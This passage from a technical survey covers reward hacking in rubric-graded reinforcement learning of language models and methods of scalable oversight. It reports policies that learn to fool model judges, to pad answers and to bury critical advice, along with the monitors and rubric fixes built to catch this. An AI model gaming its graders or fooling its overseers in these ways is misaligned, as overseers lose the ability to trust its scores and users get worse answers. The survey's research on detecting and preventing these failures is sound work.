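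Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads the training logs and looks for such changes. It is given the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but isn't told which feature they planted. It compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis and then searches for the step at which the pattern began. The best version found the hacking in all six runs, within 16 steps of the reference point in five of them and 82 steps late in the sixth. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed the hacking in three runs. All six runs contained hacking with a single planted cause, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm or how well it would handle several weaknesses at once.

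An outside judge also has weaknesses that a policy can find. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, describes policies trained with judges that reason before they grade. The policies' answers fooled both those judges and the stronger judge the researchers used as an outside check. One policy won 89.6% of its comparisons on a creative writing benchmark this way.

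### Leaving out criteria at random

A model gains most from a shortcut when the same criterion rewards it at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes a random part of each rubric at each step, usually 30% to 50% of the criteria. It always keeps at least three, and it uses the same selection for all rollouts in a group so that their rewards remain comparable. The judge still checks every criterion in one call, so the method needs no extra compute.

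Dropout doesn't change which answers score higher on average, but it makes some rewards less dependable. Let $d_k$ be the number of points by which an answer beats its group's average on criterion $k$. If each criterion is dropped with probability $f$, the answer's total lead has

$$\text{mean } (1-f)\sum_k d_k \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{variance } f(1-f)\sum_k d_k^2$$

If two replies each lead by 6 points, one through a single 6-point criterion and the other through six 1-point criteria, then with $f = 0.5$ both lead by 3 points on average. The standard deviation is 3 for the first reply and about 1.2 for the second, so the first gets a much noisier signal. The noise might slow the learning of tricks that satisfy one criterion, though the researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

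They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much per token, graded answers to questions from other benchmarks. In the medical run without dropout, its score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. These are Claude's scores for the 8B model:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine: best score | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
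|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the policy lost 21.5 points after its peak without dropout and 16.4 with 50% dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a score of 67.5%, ten points above the average with dropout late in training. Dropout is therefore most useful when developers can't check often enough to stop training near the peak.

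Dropping 60% was too much, leaving the late medical score at 27.7%, slightly lower than without dropout. POW3R, the reweighting method described earlier, scored even lower, at 27.0%, perhaps because it concentrates the reward on fewer criteria. However, the test left out the part of POW3R that balances weights within categories, because the RubricHub criteria had no categories.

Many rubrics state one requirement several times in different words. If three criteria all ask for a clear structure, dropping each independently with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues' *Block Dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so the whole requirement disappears half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in six comparisons.

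Chance could explain some of these gains, because nearly every result comes from a single training run. The researchers repeated only one run, the 4B model in medicine with 50% dropout, and its late scores were 26.2% and 23.1%. The late score without dropout was 23.2%, so dropout appeared to add three points in one run and nothing in the other.

### Stopping one failure from being bought off

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to scoring answers with a weighted sum, which lets a policy make up for a missed decision with easier material. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measured how the reward changed. Naming one more item from the rubric, without explaining it, raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed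 it.

Their remedy, ProRubric, divides a rubric's criteria into two to five groups, and a group earns its points only if the answer meets all of it:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$, counting penalties as positive. Earlier, two replies to the warfarin question tied at 0.5. Reply A was thorough but recommended naproxen, and reply B only gave the bleeding warning. Suppose one group contains the warning (weight 5) and the rule against naproxen or aspirin (5), and another contains the safer option (3) and the question about other medicines (2). Reply A passes only the second group and earns 5/15, or 0.33, while reply B passes only the first and earns 10/15, or 0.67.

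Before training, a model rewrites each group of criteria as a short paragraph, and the judge gives one verdict per paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a *failure clause*, a condition under which the answer earns no credit for that group, whatever else it contains. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the method turned 32 criteria into four groups. An answer earns no credit for the group on recognising an emergency if it doesn't recommend urgent medical evaluation.

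The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with several versions of the reward and tested the resulting models on HealthBench. *Coverage* is the usual score on the criteria for each conversation. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, such as whether an emergency referral is clear and not buried in text.

| Reward in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
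| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum plus a criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric plus that criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

One test prompt is just "My baby has a fever." The policy trained with the weighted sum answered in 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The policy trained with ProRubric answered in 5,277 characters and met both.

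These figures, averaged over three training runs, show that the way points are combined matters. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost in training, which left two thirds of the loss. Shortening the answers recovered almost none. Adding one criterion, which asked the reply to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, recovered 8.2 points while keeping the weighted sum. That supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view that missing criteria are also a cause.

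ProRubric helps, but only partly. Its policy still scored 17 points lower on appropriateness than the untrained model and wrote answers three times as long, because points still add up across groups. A simpler method, in which the judge reads the original list and gives one overall mark, produced almost identical scores. A model trained to imitate high-scoring answers from the RubricHub collection scored 66.3 for appropriateness and had about the same coverage as ProRubric, but it got worse at medical and science exam questions.

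Larger groups also bring back the earlier problem of identical rewards. When the researchers merged the whole rubric into a single group, all the answers in about two thirds of the sampled sets earned the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from those sets.

The measured size of the collapse depends on which model judges the answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the judge for the table, agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agree with one another. Its scores showed a 28-point loss of appropriateness, but scores from a model in the same family as the training judge showed a loss of 8 points. The researchers propose studies with human participants as a next step.

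### Checking the trained model

No single measure covers both faults, so a developer needs several checks, with the decisions they lead to settled before training starts:

1. Test the reward on edited answers before training. Delete the most important sentence from some, and add a list of loosely relevant terms to others. If the first edit costs little and the second pays, change the rubric or the way it adds up points.
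2. At regular intervals, such as every 25 steps, have judges from other model families grade a fixed set of a few hundred answers against the full rubric. Compare their score with the training judge's, and compute the exploitation rate.
3. Have the same outside judges compare the current policy with the original model without a rubric, in both orders. Use at least two model families and take any disagreement between them as a reason to read the answers.
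4. Record the length of the answers, the number of factual claims and the number of false ones. Track the criteria that forbid something separately from those that ask for something, because the second kind usually dominates the total.
5. Stop when the outside score has stayed below its best value for three checks in a row, or when the rubric-free judges turn against the policy. A single dip isn't enough. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score went from 37.9 to 36.9 and back to 37.9 before it declined for good. Then return to the best checkpoint and test it on new prompts, since the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck.
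6. Have experts compare that checkpoint's answers with the original model's, without a rubric and without knowing which is which. Ask which answer they would rather give to the person who asked, and have them mark every false or dangerous statement.

Expert comparison is the only one of these checks that doesn't rely on a language model's opinion, and neither of the two studies of the second fault included it. Mahmoud and colleagues had experts grade individual criteria, but not compare the trained model's answers with the original's. Comparing 200 pairs of answers at five minutes each would take about 17 hours, and a 60% win rate for the trained model would be enough to conclude that the experts prefer it overall.

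The new answers will probably be longer, and experts often favour longer answers, so some pairs should contain answers of similar length. If the new model wins only when its answers are longer, or wins overall but makes more dangerous statements, the developer should keep the original model and fix the rubric before training again.

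## Training when no available expert can check the whole answer

Expert comparisons are useful only if the experts can tell which answer is better. Suppose the woman on warfarin also has failing kidneys and an irregular heartbeat, and asks which of her nine medicines she could stop. A cardiologist, a kidney specialist and a pharmacist can each judge part of a reply, but perhaps none can judge all of it. On other questions, one expert can follow the whole answer but still tends to misjudge it.

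*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is about this second kind of task, where there are no clear criteria and human judgement is systematically flawed. Its main example is research into whether an advanced AI system is safe, but most of the argument applies to any subject.

### Errors that extra judges can't remove

Comparisons and rubrics both pass on the experts' mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Those physicists would probably have preferred explanations of light that included the ether, and their rubrics might have given points for mentioning it. Either signal would have trained a policy to describe something that doesn't exist.

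Training makes this worse because the policy unlearns the mistakes that human reviewers catch but keeps the ones they miss. Similarly, a policy trained against a model judge learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

A strong model may not overcome the errors of the teachers it learns from. Leike (2024), in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an OpenAI experiment in which large models learned from labels written by much smaller ones. The large models clearly outperformed their teachers on a range of language tasks, but barely did so at predicting which answer people prefer, the task that matters here. Leike warns that the experiment is only an analogy for learning from human labels, because people differ from small models.

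Judges can also agree because they share a mistake, like the earlier pair who always picked the longer answer, and a larger panel doesn't solve this. Here are three imaginary panels of five judges who give yes-or-no verdicts:

| Panel | Each judge is right | All five agree | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 80% | 33% | 0.1% |
| All wrong together on 15% of questions, otherwise unrelated errors | 80% | 78% | 19% |
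| Unrelated errors | 95% | 77% | almost none |

The second and third panels agree equally often and their split votes look nearly the same, but one of them is wrong in about a fifth of its unanimous verdicts. A developer who sees only the verdicts can't tell which one. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the panel, such as an experiment, a later outcome or a source the judges hadn't read.

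Model judges are especially likely to share errors, because they learn from similar data. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) measured how much a model's answers improve when a second model filters them. The improvement was smaller when both models came from the same family, especially for larger models and those with extra training in reasoning. Judges from other families, like the panels described earlier, reduce this problem but may still share some errors.

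Evidence also suggests that training tolerates a fair number of judging errors. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that a cheap, imperfect judge is often enough to train a good policy. But the same reference judges measured both the cheap judge's accuracy and the quality of the trained policies, and the paper acknowledges that this doesn't rule out biases the reference judges share.

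### Letting specialists rule options out

A cardiologist who can't name a patient's disease may still be sure that it isn't a heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from judgments like this alone.

The method needs multiple-choice questions with $K$ options and one specialist for each option. For every question, a program picks a specialist at random and asks whether that specialist's option is the answer. A "yes" gives the full answer, but the far more common "no" rules out only one option.

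Now take the questions where a specialist said "no", and let $A$ be the model's unknown accuracy on them. When the model is right, it never picks the ruled-out option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the $K-1$ wrong options, and the ruling is equally likely to have hit any of them. The rate $r$ at which the model picks the ruled-out option is therefore

$$r = (1 - A)\cdot\frac{1}{K-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A = 1 - (K-1)\,r$$

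If there are four options and the model picks the ruled-out one 10% of the time, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%, and nobody has to know the right answers to calculate this.

The derivation assumes that every wrong option has the same chance of being ruled out, which is why the program chooses the specialist. If specialists could choose, they might reject the most obviously wrong option, which the model also rarely picks. The model might then pick the rejected option 5% of the time instead of 10%, and the formula would give 85% for a model whose accuracy is 70%. The specialists also have to be right. If 2% of the options they reject are correct, the estimate for this model falls to about 66%.

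Rulings also carry less information than answers. The variance of the estimate from $n$ rulings is

$$\frac{(A + K - 2)(1 - A)}{n}$$

compared with $A(1-A)/n$ for $n$ questions with known answers. With four options and 70% accuracy, 300 known answers give a standard error of 2.6 points and 300 rulings give 5.2. Matching the known answers would take about 1,160 rulings. The cost rises steeply with more options and a weaker model. One of Yin and colleagues' tests asks which of 16 industries a Japanese financial report comes from, and the model was right only about a fifth of the time. At that level, one known answer is worth about 70 rulings.

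Yin and colleagues then used the rulings as a training signal, in a broad sense of "training". Two search programs, ADAS and AFlow, wrote and revised workflows around a language model. One workflow, for example, extracted the key medical principles from a text before classifying it. The programs searched for workflows that scored well on 88 to 120 validation questions, using only the ruled-out options to calculate the score. The resulting workflows beat seven hand-designed ones on difficult science questions, mathematics questions and medical abstracts.

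In theory, it makes little difference whether the score is the raw rate of avoiding ruled-out options or the accuracy from the formula, because the formula is a straight line and can't change which workflow does best on a given set of questions. In practice, ADAS reached 47.2% on the science questions with the raw rate and 42.4% with the formula, but 61.6% and 67.8% on the medical abstracts. These gaps must come from chance or from how the search reacts to the size of the numbers. For their main comparison, Yin and colleagues used whichever version did better.

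No specialists took part in these experiments. The researchers generated the rulings from the known right answers, so the experiments don't test how often real specialists reject a correct option. The search also didn't change any model's weights. In principle, GRPO could use the rulings by giving a rollout 0 if it picks the ruled-out option and 1 otherwise. With four options, a right answer would then earn 1 and a wrong one 2/3 on average. But on any single question, the right option and the two remaining wrong ones would all earn 1, so the policy would have to learn from patterns across many questions.

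The larger obstacle is the multiple-choice format. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open problems can take this form. When an online service fails, for instance, each team of engineers may be able to rule out its own component. But a page of advice about nine medicines has no fixed list of options to rule out.

### Training a judge on easy cases

If experts can mark easy problems reliably, a judge could learn from those and then score answers to problems that the experts can't mark. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* on competition mathematics problems, treating difficulty levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They trained a judge on the easy problems to decide whether each step of a solution is correct, then used it to supply the rewards for the hard problems, whose answers they kept out of training.

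They did this with two sets of training data. These are the shares of test problems that a small model solved:

| Training | Easy, first set | Hard, first set | Easy, second set | Hard, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions to easy problems | 28.2% | 12.2% | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on easy problems | 42.0% | 14.1% | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on all problems, with the judge scoring the hard ones | 45.4% | 14.9% | 53.8% | 16.0% |

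The best model solved 34.0% of all problems, compared with 33.0% for an earlier model trained on every difficulty level. That is impressive for a judge trained without answers to hard problems, but most of the improvement was on easy problems. With each data set, using the judge to score hard problems in training led the model to solve only about two more of the test's roughly 262 hard problems. With another training algorithm, doing this lowered the score on hard problems from 16.0% to 10.7%.

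The judge was more useful for choosing among finished answers. Having a judge trained on introductory programming problems pick the best of 16 programs raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 6.0% to 10.7%.

Later studies disagree about how far such learning generalizes, and most of them test models that answer questions rather than models that judge answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that nearly every training method improved results on hard planning problems when the model had trained only on easy ones. But *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that models trained on easy problems failed on harder ones.

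The size of the gap in difficulty between easy and hard cases may explain some of this. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked the questions in six datasets by how thousands of language models had done on them, and divided each dataset into ten levels. Training on one level helped most on neighbouring levels and sometimes made the model worse on distant ones. They also found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had little to do with how difficult the questions were for models. A developer who trains a judge on cases that experts find easy may therefore be training it on a mixture of levels, without knowing how much harder the hard cases are for the judge.

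Two studies of judges also had mixed results. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on mathematics with checkable answers can also be useful where answers are hard to check. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), a judge trained on proofs became better at judging proofs, but on problems with a final answer, the solutions it accepted were no more likely to be correct than those it accepted before training.

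A judge can also learn the wrong lesson from easy cases. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several ways of getting a model to label statements true or false without labels for the task itself. Some methods learned from easy statements, such as which of two numbers is larger, and others used no labels at all. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two mathematics solutions, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. On political claims, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the claims' political leaning better than their truth. The methods used prompts and simple readouts of a model's internal activity. Judges trained for reinforcement learning were not tested and might do better, but nobody would notice this kind of failure without the true labels.

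Methods without labels can work well when the model already has the right concept. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a label-free method reached 80% accuracy on a task where people are right about 60% of the time, matching the result of training on the true answers. The same method did no better than guessing when the researchers secretly defined the better poem as the one that mentions the sun. A model may be just as unable to discover a specialist's private standard for a good treatment plan.

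### Learning from a few expert readings

The "fuzzy" tasks that Ye and Benton study, short stories and plans for alignment experiments, are an easier version of the problem, because the expert judges answers well but can read only a few of them. Their method keeps correcting the weak judge that did so poorly on its own:

1. Train the policy against the weak judge.
2. After a few hundred steps, or when the expert's marks start to fall, stop and sample new answers.
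3. Have the expert write detailed feedback on some of them.
4. Update the judge with the feedback and continue training.

Step 4 is to put the feedback into the judge's prompt, usually as a rubric, or to fine-tune the judge to reproduce the expert's reasoning. The table shows how much each version recovered of the gain from training directly on the expert's marks.

| Task | How the judge learned | Gain recovered | Expert readings, compared with direct training |
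|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Rubrics | up to 35% | 50 times fewer |
| Stories | Fine-tuning on less feedback | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer |
| Stories | Fine-tuning on more feedback | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Plans | Rubrics | about 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Plans | Fine-tuning | 100% | 10 times fewer |

For the plans, the rubrics did no better than the uncorrected judge, which had recovered 39%. For the stories, the first new rubric helped, but later ones hardly helped. Ye and Benton suspect that changing the judge's prompt is too weak a fix once a policy has learned to exploit the judge.

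The expert's written comments mattered more than the scores. A judge fine-tuned only on the scores broke down within 200 steps of every update, while one that learned only from the comments did as well as one that had both. This suits human experts, who may find it easier to explain what is wrong with a plan than to give it a precise score.

For the stories, the version that needed the fewest expert readings used about 3,000. At five minutes each, these would take 250 hours, and detailed comments would take longer. The "expert" was again a stronger language model, and each result comes from one or two training runs. More importantly, the method makes the judge agree with the expert, so the judge would copy the expert's systematic errors as closely as the expert's good judgement.

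### Splitting the task and arguing about it

Decomposition is meant to improve the judgement itself. A developer or a model splits the task into parts that people can check, and the verdicts on the parts determine the reward for the whole. For the woman's nine medicines, a pharmacist could check each claimed interaction, a kidney specialist the doses, and a cardiologist the advice on her heartbeat. Any part that is still too hard to check can be split again. Unlike ruling out options, decomposition works for open-ended answers, provided that the whole is correct when its parts are. Three pieces of sound advice can still conflict, so somebody has to check how they fit together.

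Debate and criticism rely on flaws often being easier to confirm than to find. In a debate, two models defend opposing answers before a human judge, and the winner earns the reward. This encourages each model to point out the weakest step in the other's case, so the judge doesn't have to check everything. In the simpler version, one model criticises an answer and the judge reads the criticism before giving a verdict. If both models and the judge share a mistaken belief, neither model will point it out.

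Leike reports two experiments of this kind from OpenAI. In the first, people inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and a model learned to point them out. After this training, the model missed fewer inserted bugs. But when people used its criticism to judge real programs without running them, their accuracy rose so little that the increase may have been due to chance.

The second experiment trained a model to write solutions that are easy to check. One model wrote correct solutions to school mathematics problems, another wrote wrong ones that were meant to look right, and a small third model learned to tell them apart. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds per solution judged the answers more accurately and more quickly. Ordinary training for correct answers made people's judgements less accurate. However, the model trained to be easy to check solved considerably fewer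 problems than it otherwise could have.

### The dispute over hard judgements

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that any of these methods yet gives a reliable signal where human judgement is systematically wrong. They argue that when a model is trained on easier tasks, nobody can measure how well its training carries over to the harder ones. For example, a developer might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it becomes good at designing new ones. Checking whether it has requires someone who can recognise a good new test, which is the ability that was missing. They don't think good results in fields like creative writing remove this doubt, because people can judge writing fairly well.

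They object that, even with decomposition and debate, some of the parts will still need difficult judgements, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one, and that the verdicts on the parts may be hard to combine. Suppose a conclusion rests on ten studies, each with a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If all ten studies depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten mislead is at least one in ten. A reward that only adds up ten favourable verdicts would be the same in both cases.

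The best reply to these objections comes from Leike's talk, given almost two years earlier. Leike argues that evaluating research is easier than producing it, and that the gap widens when models help evaluate. Developers can also measure progress without knowing the right answers, by inserting a flaw into an answer of unknown quality and checking whether the judge prefers the original. Other models can learn to insert subtler and more serious flaws, which makes the test harder as judges improve.

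Bowkis and colleagues partly concede this, writing that decomposition is useful as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. How often that holds is, they say, an open question. Some evidence suggests that the advantage is smallest on hard tasks, where it would help most. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that tasks that are easy to solve also tend to be easy to check, and that checking helps more with logic and mathematics than with recalling facts.

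Inserted flaws are also limited because somebody has to think of them, and no expert would know to insert an error that every expert shares. Leike notes that it is difficult to make inserted flaws resemble natural mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues propose using finished research projects whose results appeared after a model's training data ends. The developer knows how each project turned out, and can therefore compare a judge's verdicts on the model's proposals with what the experiments found.
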